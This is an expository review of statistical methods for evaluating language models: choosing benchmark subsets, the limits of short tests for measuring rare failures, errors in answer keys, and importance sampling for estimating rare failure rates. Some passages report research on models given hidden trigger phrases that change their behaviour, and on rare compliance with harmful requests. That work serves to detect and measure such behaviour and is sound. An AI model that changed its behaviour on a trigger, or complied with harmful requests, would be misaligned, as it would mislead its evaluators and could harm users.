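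Having only five source models favours simple methods. SparseEval has to train a neural network on five full scores, while its developers used about 5,000. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, used 12 source models and found the same effect with a simpler method, ridge regression on random items. The correlation between estimated and full scores, averaged over a range of subset sizes, was 0.85 for ridge regression and 0.89 for the plain average of random items. Ridge regression had done well with similar targets in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

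When Ling and colleagues increased the number of source models to as many as 1,000 on 12 text benchmarks, the learned methods improved and BestRand was only comparable to the best of them. The subsets contained 20 percent of each benchmark, or about 2,800 items for MMLU. A plain random sample of that size already has an average error of about 0.6 points, which left other methods little room to improve. The result is weak evidence about subsets of 50 or 100 items, where a large response matrix is most useful.

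The cost of the probes also matters. On text benchmarks, BestRand's error was 16 percent lower than that of a random sample, which would need about 40 percent more items to match it. But running five probes on a pool four times the size of the subset takes 20 times as many answers as testing one target model on the subset. If all models cost the same to run, BestRand recovers the cost of its probes after about 50 tests. For fewer tests, a larger random sample is a better use of the same money, unless the probes are cheap models or their results already exist.

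BestRand barely improves rankings. On text benchmarks, its average Spearman's ρ was 0.922, compared with 0.921 for random samples. This fits the theory, since raising all the scores together leaves their order almost the same.

### Choosing only the size of the subset

*MINCE* (Das, Patwari and colleagues, 2026) uses past results only to decide how many items to draw. For each candidate size, the method draws 10,000 random subsets, records the largest error among seven fully tested models on each subset, and takes the 95th percentile of these errors. The size grows in fixed steps until the next step lowers this value by less than one percentage point. The method then draws one random subset of the chosen size and keeps it for all later tests.

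This reduced MMLU from 14,042 items to 1,500, MMLU-Pro from 12,032 to 1,500, GSM8K from 1,319 to 400, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 541 to 250. On four models outside the calibration set, including one with 141 billion parameters, the average error was 0.7 points on MMLU, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 1.6 on GSM8K. Errors were larger on IFEval for three models compressed to run on laptop chips, averaging 3.6 points and reaching 8.2 for one of them.

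The standard-error formula would have given nearly the same information without any calibration. For the seven models, it predicts an average error of 0.9 points on 1,500 MMLU items and 1.6 on 400 GSM8K items, and Das and colleagues measured 0.85 and about 1.5 over 100 random draws. The simulation also gives the worst case over several models, which the formula for one model does not. But the stopping rule depends on the step size, which was 50 items for IFEval and 500 for MMLU. Smaller steps bring smaller improvements, so they would end the search sooner. A tester who needs a particular precision should set it directly.

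At these sizes, the sampling method made little difference. Uniform sampling, sampling by category and sampling from clusters of similar questions had average errors within 0.2 points of each other.

Das and colleagues also report that their subset had one-twelfth the error of tinyBenchmarks on MMLU (0.44 points against 5.26), but it had 15 times as many items. Comparing tinyBenchmarks with a random sample of the same size is more informative. By the formula, 100 random MMLU items would have an average error of about 3.6 points for these seven models, so the 100 items in tinyBenchmarks had a larger error than random items would. The same was true on GSM8K, where the error was 4.7 points against about 3.6 for random items. Seven models are a small sample, and one raised the MMLU average with an error of 17 points. Still, the result suggests that a subset calibrated on models from 2024 or earlier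 can lose its advantage on newer ones.

### When careful selection pays off

Careful selection has its strongest results when the subset is very small, the response matrix is large and the aim is to rank models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used 300 source models and measured how far apart two models' full scores must be for a subset to put them in the right order at least 80 percent of the time. On MMLU-Pro, ten items chosen by Anchor Points achieved this for models more than about 4 points apart. Anchor Points did best at such sizes, followed by tinyBenchmarks, and both beat random selection.

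The advantage disappears when the models' scores are closer. With ten items, no method correctly ordered models 2 points apart more than 65 percent of the time. With 500 items, many methods, including random sampling, did so more than 90 percent of the time. Yauney and colleagues found that comparing fairly similar models often takes about 250 items, and random sampling is already competitive at that size. Small subsets are especially unreliable for comparing models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. With 25 MMLU-Pro items, 51 percent of the pairs of instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters could not be ordered reliably.

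These methods are also useful during training. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their regression for checkpoints and for experiments on models behind the frontier, where a developer can include earlier models that cover the expected range of scores. In those conditions, its saving over a random sample is 45 percent, compared with 16 percent for BestRand. A developer who mainly wants to see whether training is still improving the model can use an adaptive test, which gave Hofmann and colleagues much smoother curves. The final checkpoints of an unusually successful run may still score higher than the source models, in which case the regression will underestimate them.

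It is less clear whether careful selection helps without past results. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) chooses items from their text alone, so that every item in a collection of benchmarks is close in meaning to a chosen one. In tests with 18 frontier models, 35 benchmarks and more than 61,000 prompts, this preserved scores better than 12 other methods did. But when Ling and colleagues applied the same selection rule to single benchmarks, keeping 20 percent of the items, its error was often well above that of a random sample. This may be because meaning helps to divide a budget among benchmarks but is a poor guide to difficulty within one.

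### Matching the method to the conditions

| Conditions | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| No past results, or results for only a few models | Random sample with a plain average, with its size set by the standard-error formula |
| A few cheap probe models and many later tests | BestRand |
| Target probably stronger than the source models | AIPW on a random subset |
| At least 30 source models and similar targets | mRMR items with kernel ridge regression |
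| Hundreds of source models, a budget of 10 to 50 items, and models several points apart | Anchor Points, for ranking only |
| Checkpoints from one training run | Adaptive testing, or regression if all checkpoints must run the same items |
| Two models about 2 points apart | At least 500 random items, the same for both models |

When the tester doesn't know how strong the target model is, a random subset is the safest choice, because the same answers can be used for a plain average, ridge regression and AIPW. If the plain average is well within the source models' range of scores and agrees with the regression estimate to within sampling error, the regression estimate is probably more precise. If the plain average is above the best source model's score or much higher than the regression estimate, AIPW is the better choice. The tester can't make this check after running only medium-difficulty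 items.

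## Why these methods say little about rare failures on saturated benchmarks

The methods described so far help a tester compare a model's capability with that of other models. Sometimes the tester instead wants to know how often a model fails at a task it can nearly always do, such as refusing a dangerous request or adding up an invoice. Short tests measure this poorly, and for very low failure rates even the full benchmark is too small.

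### Capability and failure rate

An estimate within 2 percentage points of the true score is good enough for many comparisons on a benchmark where scores run from 40 to 80 percent. But if a model fails on only 0.1 percent of the inputs that a benchmark represents, an estimate that close could put its failure rate anywhere from zero to 2.1 percent. Over a million requests, that range is zero to 21,000 failures, when the true number is about 1,000.

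A low estimation error is also easy to achieve here. A tester who ran no items and reported 100 percent would be off by 0.1 points, a smaller error than any method achieved in the earlier comparisons, but would miss every failure.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes general capability from the rate of rare failures. It describes anchor points, tinyBenchmarks and adaptive testing as ways to measure general capability on benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Accuracies of 99.9 and 99.999 percent look almost identical on a leaderboard, but they correspond to 1,000 and 10 failures per million requests.

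### Items that every model passes

If the source models are strong, they all pass most of the items on a saturated benchmark. The column for such an item in the response matrix contains only ones, so its variance is zero. The methods then have nothing to learn from it:

- Anchor Points compares items by correlation, which is undefined for right-or-wrong results that never vary. The version that clusters whole columns tends to put all these items in one group with one anchor. Suppose the group makes up 90 percent of the benchmark and the target fails each of its items one time in 1,000. The estimate will then normally include no failures from the group, but about one test in 1,000 will put the score 90 points too low.
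- For mRMR, the item has an uncertainty of 0 bits, so it shares no information with the full score. Even an item that one model in 1,000 fails has only 0.011 bits.
- Ridge regression gives the item a weight of zero, as it does for items that no source model solves, so a failure on it would not change the estimate.
- AIPW remains valid, but results that never vary cannot help to predict where the target will fail, so on these items it is no more precise than a plain random sample.

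Adding weaker source models introduces some variance in the item scores, but this only shows which items weak models tend to get wrong. A strong model's rare failures may be on different items.

Many researchers first remove items that do little to distinguish the models, as *metabench* does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with identical results for all models from their safety benchmarks, reasoning that these carry no information about differences between those models. Spagliardi and colleagues required a minimum variance for each item, which has the same effect with their 29 to 82 models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items because every text-generating model gave the same answer. The models were right on most of these items, and a large share came from safety tests.

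Removing items that every model passes makes sense for ranking, since they don't help tell the models apart. But for a tester who wants to measure the failure rate on easy tasks, these items make up most of the test.

### Why adaptive tests skip easy items

An adaptive test chooses the item with the highest Fisher information, which is a²P(1 − P) in the two-parameter model. A model of ability 3 has a logistic(6), or 99.75 percent, chance of correctly answering an easy item with a = 1 and b = −3, so the item's information is 0.9975 × 0.0025 = 0.0025. An item with a = 1 and b = 3 has an information of 0.25, a hundred times as much. The test will therefore skip the easy item as long as better-matched ones remain. A thousand of these easy items would give the ability estimate a standard error of 0.64, about the same as ten matched items would.

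The tester can still calculate a failure rate for the easy items without running any of them, but the result depends entirely on the shape of the curve at its far end, where the calibration data contain almost no failures. The rate may look precise anyway. After 100 matched items, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2. The formula predicts that the model fails 0.25 percent of the easy items, and an error of 0.2 in ability would change this rate by only about a fifth.

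Running the easy items would not fully correct the prediction. Suppose the model solves half of the 100 matched items and then fails ten of 1,000 easy ones, an observed failure rate of 1 percent. The ability that best fits all 1,100 answers is 2.73, which predicts a failure rate of 0.32 percent on the easy items. The formula represents the model by a single number, its ability, and the matched items largely determine that number, so the formula treats most of the unexpected failures as noise.

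In the two-parameter model, the chance of success on every item approaches 100 percent as ability grows, so the model cannot account for slips. The four-parameter model can account for them through the feasibility parameter d. Land and Bikel call d the upper asymptote, trace it to a 1981 paper by Barton and Lord, and say it allows for accidental mistakes by very able test-takers. The table shows how d changes the predicted failure rate on the easy item, assuming no guessing.

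| Ability | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with d = 1 | 0.25% | 0.034% | 0.0045% |
| Failure rate with d = 0.999 | 0.35% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

At ability 7, the two predictions differ by a factor of more than 20, but calibration data can hardly distinguish a d of 0.999 from a d of 1. A d of 0.999 means that very strong models slip once in 1,000 attempts, and most calibrations have at most a few hundred answers per item. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a slip parameter to their analysis of up to 192 models, the fit did not improve on any of eight benchmarks. This result would be likely even if the models did slip once in 1,000 attempts.

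A deeper limitation is that the formula gives all very strong models the same slip rate on an item, because the parameter d belongs to the item. Kim and colleagues found that failure rates actually differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracies above 99.9 percent.

Item response theory has a tool for detecting odd failures, the person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's whole pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on models they had instructed to behave with maximum caution, either in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. The statistic flagged 80 to 100 percent of these runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models. The pattern stood out because the instructions changed the models' behaviour on whole groups of items, and a single failure in 1,000 answers would be much harder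 to detect.

### How little a perfect score proves

A random sample avoids these selection and modelling problems, but it needs to be very large to reveal rare failures. If a model fails 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that it passes all 100 independently drawn items is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A tester who sees 100 right answers therefore can't tell this model from one that never fails.

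The same calculation gives an upper bound. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives np ≈ 3, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Items passed without a failure | Chance of this at a failure rate of 0.1% | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
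|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,319 (all of GSM8K) | 27% | 0.23% |
| 14,000 (about the size of MMLU) | less than one in a million | 0.021% |
| 300,000 | practically zero | 0.001% |

A perfect score on all of GSM8K is compatible with 2,300 failures in a million similar problems. To show that the failure rate is below 0.001 percent, a tester would need about 300,000 correct answers with no failures, or perfect scores on 227 benchmarks of that size. Running the same 1,319 questions 227 times would show how often the model fails on those questions, but not how often it fails on new ones, some of which it might nearly always get wrong.

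Comparing two models is just as difficult. If one fails 0.1 percent of the time and the other 0.2 percent, they would average 1.3 and 2.6 failures on 1,319 items. If the failures are independent, the less reliable model will do at least as well as the other about a third of the time.

Estimating a failure rate takes many more items than putting an upper bound on it. The relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so getting it down to 10 percent requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 0.001 percent, that means 10 million runs, which Kim and colleagues also find.

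The 3/n rule also shows that there is only weak evidence for discarding items that every source model passes. If 114 independent models each answer an item once and all get it right, their average failure rate on it could still be as high as 2.6 percent.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

On many benchmarks, errors in the test are more common than the failures the tester wants to count. If 1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 1 percent of the time, which hides the difference between true failure rates of 0.1 and 0.01 percent.

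Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They ran several leading models on each question and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected one. The paper reports that 5 percent of the questions were flawed, but these counts give 9 percent. The true share may be even higher, because they didn't inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key.

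Bad questions accounted for 48 percent of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K, and for at least 75 percent on eight of the 14 benchmarks where the team could make the comparison. The remaining errors were real, so removing the bad questions makes each failure meaningful, but it also makes the benchmark smaller. OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, which had the lowest overall error rate in the study, failed two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, or 0.7 percent. With so few questions, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.6 percent. Kim and colleagues cite the result as a failure rate of around 0.1 percent, which is at the bottom of that range.

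Some of the real failures followed patterns that an overall accuracy figure does not show. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event in more than 85 percent of newly generated examples. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

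Later audits found more flawed questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions whose results correlated unusually weakly or negatively with results on other questions. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and on the worst benchmark 84 percent were flawed. In GSM8K, an expert found 16 invalid questions in addition to the 88 of 997 that the earlier cleaning had marked. Some faults were in the grading. On one question, for example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After revision, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top.

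Land and Bikel used the upper asymptote to find wrong answer keys. For each item, they fitted one curve that rises to 100 percent at high ability and another that falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are more likely to reject the key, so the key is probably wrong. Of the items this method flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. These shares are approximate because the reference labels came mainly from GPT-5.4, not human experts. Still, if about 3 percent of the unflagged items are doubtful, removing the flagged ones does not make a benchmark clean enough to measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

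*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 152 apparent failures on three sets of publicly sourced physics problems. The auditors attributed 148 of them to errors in the benchmark or the grader and four to the model.

Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive tests avoid many mislabelled questions on MMLU. Strong models typically fail a mislabelled question that weaker ones pass, but a strong model's real failure on an easy question looks the same in the response matrix. A method that avoids such questions may therefore avoid real failures too. Someone has to read the question and the answer to tell a labelling error from a real failure.

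### Telling strong models apart

Several studies report that their methods still work when scores approach the maximum. Fluid Benchmarking supports this by showing that scores rise more steadily during training. On HellaSwag, the correlation between OLMo2-7B's scores and the order of its checkpoints was 0.99 with adaptive testing and 0.91 with random items. This helps a developer who wants to know whether a later checkpoint is more capable. But the improvement comes from giving better checkpoints harder items, so it does not show how often the model fails on easy ones.

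When two models both solve a problem, the transcripts of their work may still show which one is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested this idea on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

1. Take the models from one half-year as references, and call an item saturated if the three most capable of them all solved it.
2. Collect the transcripts of correct solutions to up to 100 saturated items, both from the references and from models released in the next half-year.
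3. Show a judge model pairs of these transcripts and ask which came from the more capable model.
4. Use the references, whose abilities are known, to convert the judge's choices into a predicted ability for each new model.
5. Compare the prediction with the new model's measured ability on the harder, unsaturated items.

For 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. The gain was clearest in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In science and mathematics, the improvement was not statistically significant.

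The method can fail when models start to work in a new way. In early 2025, when the first reasoning models entered the data, the judge's squared error in mathematics was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others. The judge underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the error, but only to 3.37.

Many companies do not release their models' reasoning. Without it, the judge's errors on coding, cybersecurity and science rose three- to fourfold. Even so, its predictions for six closed models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all beat the baseline.

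The study shows that a saturated benchmark can still help predict how a model will do on harder tasks. The study does not measure failure rates, because the procedure discards every wrong answer before the judge sees it, so two models with equally impressive correct solutions could fail at very different rates.

### Short safety tests

Safety testers often care most about rare failures, because a single harmful answer can matter. Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks and compared its rankings of ten held-out models with those from the full benchmarks. The table gives Spearman's ρ for the shortest adaptive test that reached a ρ of 0.90, and for a random sample of the same number of items. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 when the team stopped at just over 3,000 items.

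| | Full benchmark | Short test | Adaptive items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The most striking reduction in test size is on AIR-Bench, a large collection of harmful requests, where six items gave nearly the same ranking as 5,694. With 38 items, random selection did almost as well, with a ρ of 0.93 against 0.94. On HarmBench and SafetyBench, random selection did better than the adaptive test.

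These figures all concern how the models rank. If a model responded safely to six randomly drawn requests, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses would be 39 percent. (The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few items.) Six adaptively chosen items do not justify even that bound, because they are not a random sample of harmful requests.

Estimated scores from short safety tests have the same limitation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items each, with root-mean-square errors of 4 to 7 points. These tests can detect a large change in a model's behaviour between checkpoints, but their error is at least 40 times a failure rate of 0.1 percent. They also warn that reproducing a benchmark's result with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

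The results on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people, come closest to measuring rare failures. Of 77 models, 67 had a safety score above 0.95, and their ability estimates from the full benchmark ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by almost five units in estimated ability. On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. The difference between the two models is real, but the safer model's failure rate remains very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from almost zero to 0.56 percent. A random subset of 51 items would leave out the item that produced its one unsafe response 95 percent of the time.

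## Measuring rare failure rates directly: sampling where failures are likely

A reliable model handles nearly all the inputs in a plain random sample correctly, so it takes about 300,000 passing runs to rule out a failure rate above 0.001 percent. Importance sampling draws more often from the inputs where the model is likely to fail, then corrects the result for this oversampling.

### Weighting each failure

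Let P be the distribution of inputs for which the tester wants the failure rate, and Q the distribution from which the tester actually draws. After n draws, the estimate is

estimate = (f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n)/n, where w = P(z)/Q(z)

Here f is 1 if the model fails on input z and 0 if it passes. If Q draws an input twice as often as P would, each failure on it counts half. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, as long as Q can draw every input on which the model can fail. AIPW uses the same kind of weight when some items are more likely to be selected. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces importance sampling back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

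Suppose a question has one parameter with ten equally likely values. The model fails 1 percent of the time when the value is 7 and never otherwise, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 percent. The table compares 10,000 runs with values drawn from P with 10,000 runs that all use the value 7.

| | Drawn from P | Only the value 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.1 |
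| Variance per run | 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 | 0.1² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.032 points | 0.010 points |

The variance falls about tenfold, so 1,000 runs on the value 7 are worth 10,000 ordinary ones.

The gain can be much larger when failures are consistent. If one value in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, the failure rate is again 0.1 percent, but a single run on the bad value gives exactly that rate. In general, the variance is smallest when Q draws each input in proportion to its probability under P times the square root of its chance of failure. Knowing all those chances would make the test unnecessary, so practical methods have to approximate them.

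### When Q misses a kind of failure

Now suppose the value 3 also fails 1 percent of the time, which doubles the true rate to 0.2 percent. A tester who runs only the value 7 will still report about 0.1 percent, with a narrow margin of error and no sign that half the failures are missing.

It hardly helps if Q draws the value 3 only very rarely. Suppose Q draws 3 once in 1,000 runs and 7 otherwise. A test of 10,000 runs will then include about ten runs with the value 3. In 90 percent of such tests, none of the ten fails and the estimate is about 0.1 percent. In most of the others, one fails with a weight of 100 and the estimate is about 1.1 percent. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but almost every one is badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when Q produces many more failures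 than P.

Hesterberg's remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws from P with probability λ and from Q otherwise, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the value 3 comes up about 109 times in 10,000 runs, and in a third of tests none of those runs fails. With λ = 0.5, it comes up about 505 times, and this happens in fewer than 1 percent of tests.

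The protection reduces efficiency somewhat when Q was already right. In the original example, where only the value 7 fails, the gain drops from tenfold to about 9 with λ = 0.1 and to 5.5 with λ = 0.5. In lecture slides titled *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) gives a formula showing that, for rare failures, even a bad Q yields a variance at most about 1/λ times that of plain random sampling. With λ = 0.1, a bad Q could therefore still make the variance about ten times larger.

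### Learning Q from the failures

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to nine templates made from GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each template has replaceable names and numbers, which give roughly 100,000 variants. In one template, the task is to find how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls and the fraction of those that are blue. Under P, every variant is equally likely. A formula computes each correct answer, which avoids most of the answer-key errors that make ordinary benchmarks unreliable at this level of precision.

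The model answers each variant K times, and the variant counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong or the vote is tied. This removes many accidental errors and leaves the variants the model consistently gets wrong. The measured failure rate is therefore that of majority voting, which can be far below the rate for a single answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on one template, the measured rate fell from 0.150 percent with four votes to 0.061 percent with 16.

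To find a good Q, the team used the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s for simulating rare events:

1. Start with a Q that gives every value of every parameter the same chance.
2. Draw N variants from Q, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. For each parameter, calculate what share of the failures has each value, weighting every failure by P/Q.
4. Move Q a tenth of the way toward those shares. If there were no failures, leave Q as it is.
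5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then mix in 10, 30 or 50 percent of P.

In the example with ten values, every failure has the value 7. The first round raises that value's chance of selection from 10 to 19 percent, the second to 27 percent and the tenth to 69 percent.

The small steps keep Q from concentrating too early on a few chance failures, but the method can still find one kind of failure and miss another. Owen shows this by estimating the probability that the larger of two normally distributed numbers exceeds 6. Either number can exceed 6, but the method shifted only one of them upward, so its estimate was about half the true probability.

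After the final round, the 99 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.58 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted results fw. The team repeated each test 100 times and used only settings whose intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of the repetitions. An ordinary tester can't run this check because it requires knowing the true rate.

### How concentrated the failures were

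The study tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their failures clustered on particular values in the templates. On the juggling template, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one such case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sweetening drinks, 86 percent of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with one cup of water. Qwen tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, though the template's odd wording, which adds teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, may have contributed.

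Kim and colleagues define the gain as the number of inputs uniform sampling needs to reach a given interval width, divided by the number their method needs. The table shows some of their results with λ = 0.1.

| Model | Template | Votes | Failure rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.308% | 17 |
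| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish lengths | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fish lengths | 16 | 0.033% | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fish lengths | 16 | 0.025% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | 1.0 |

The gain of 156 is exceptional. The median gain was 4.6 across the 17 model-template pairs with measurable failures at the largest number of votes. The concentration figures for the exceptional case imply that nearly every failure involved the product 35 × 43, which appears in one in 540 variants, and that the model failed on about half of those. With only four votes, accidental errors on other variants made the failures less concentrated, and the gain was 1.06.

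A strong pattern in the failures doesn't guarantee a large gain. Even the best choice of how often to draw 2/7, the fraction where gpt-oss-20b fails most, would cut the variance only about threefold. The other 18 percent of failures are among the remaining 30 fractions, which Q draws less often, so each of those failures carries a large weight.

The method can separate models that look the same on a leaderboard. On the fish template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of variants and Qwen on 0.0614 percent, and their confidence intervals are far apart. Both models are more than 99.9 percent accurate, and on a random test the size of GSM8K, each would average less than one failure.

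However, the order of the models depends on the template. On a question about dice, the failure rates were 7.2 percent for Qwen, 2.6 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 percent for Gemini. The paper states that all error rates were well below 1 percent, but the rates for Qwen and gpt-oss-20b here are higher.

### What the savings leave out

The experiment simulated the savings by drawing votes from 16 to 40 stored answers to each variant, because generating fresh answers for every repetition would have cost too much. The reported gains therefore apply to a fixed collection of answers. They also come from the best combinations of round size and final sample size, which the team picked after seeing the results. A tester has to choose these settings in advance and will usually save less.

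The inference count includes only one inference per input, however many votes the input needs. This does not change the gain over uniform sampling, which needs the same votes, but it leaves out much of the computation. A million inputs with 16 votes each require 16 million answers.

The method works only if the tester can describe the inputs with a few parameters and failures cluster at certain values of those parameters. Requests for medical advice or help with a crime have no such obvious parameters. Even within a template, Q treats the parameters as independent. If the model fails on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, Q will also sample 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, whether or not the model fails on them.

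The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999 percent accuracy, which is a failure rate of 0.001 percent. The lowest failure rate the paper measures is 0.017 percent, 17 times as high. The introduction also says that the failure rates at 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy differ by an order of magnitude, but they differ by a factor of 100.

For ten of the 27 pairs of model and template, the team saw no failures with eight votes. Q cannot improve until the first failure appears, and at a rate of 0.001 percent, even a round of 100,000 inputs contains only one failure on average. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the same difficulty for target outputs that small language models produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Importance sampling over the input text often found no input that triggered the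 output, and so returned an estimate of zero.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A model can also fail rarely on a single prompt, because its answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74 percent of them when each was tried 10,000 times.

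To estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample answers from Q, an unsafe version of the same model created by shifting its internal activations toward those seen in harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under Q. The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe model. It samples only from the original and repeatedly shifts the budget toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

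Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a method for developers who have trained a model to avoid some failure and want to know how rare it has become. In their main example, Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. ALE has three steps:

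1. Amplify. For each possible next token, take its log-probability under the model before the fine-tuning, add α times the amount by which the fine-tuning lowered it, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With α = −1 this gives the fine-tuned model, with α = 0 the earlier one, and with larger values a model that fails more and more often.
2. Locate. Generate a small batch of answers at each of several values of α and measure how far their probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. This needs no grading. It indicates where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line.
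3. Estimate. Grade 1,024 answers at one suitable value, α*. The share of failures gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failed answers show how fast the rate changes with α. Extend the line back to α = −1.

In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 answers (12 percent) failed. Suppose the natural logarithm of the failure rate rises by 1.5 for each unit of α. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units below α*, so its estimated failure rate is 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Measuring that rate with any precision by direct count would require hundreds of thousands of answers.

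Across 41 tests with failure rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling, which can underestimate the rate when the amplified model misses some of the fine-tuned model's failures. On one programming task, none of the fine-tuned model's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting gave about one-eightieth of the directly measured rate of 0.012 percent, while extending the line gave 1.3 times that rate. For an earlier checkpoint on the same task, the amplified model reproduced about 90 percent of the failures. Reweighting was then off by a factor of 1.3, and extending the line was off by a factor of five.

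A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning, though it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside testers can't get for most commercial systems. The evidence so far comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Extrapolation can also go from a small set of queries to a large one, as in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in this range the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

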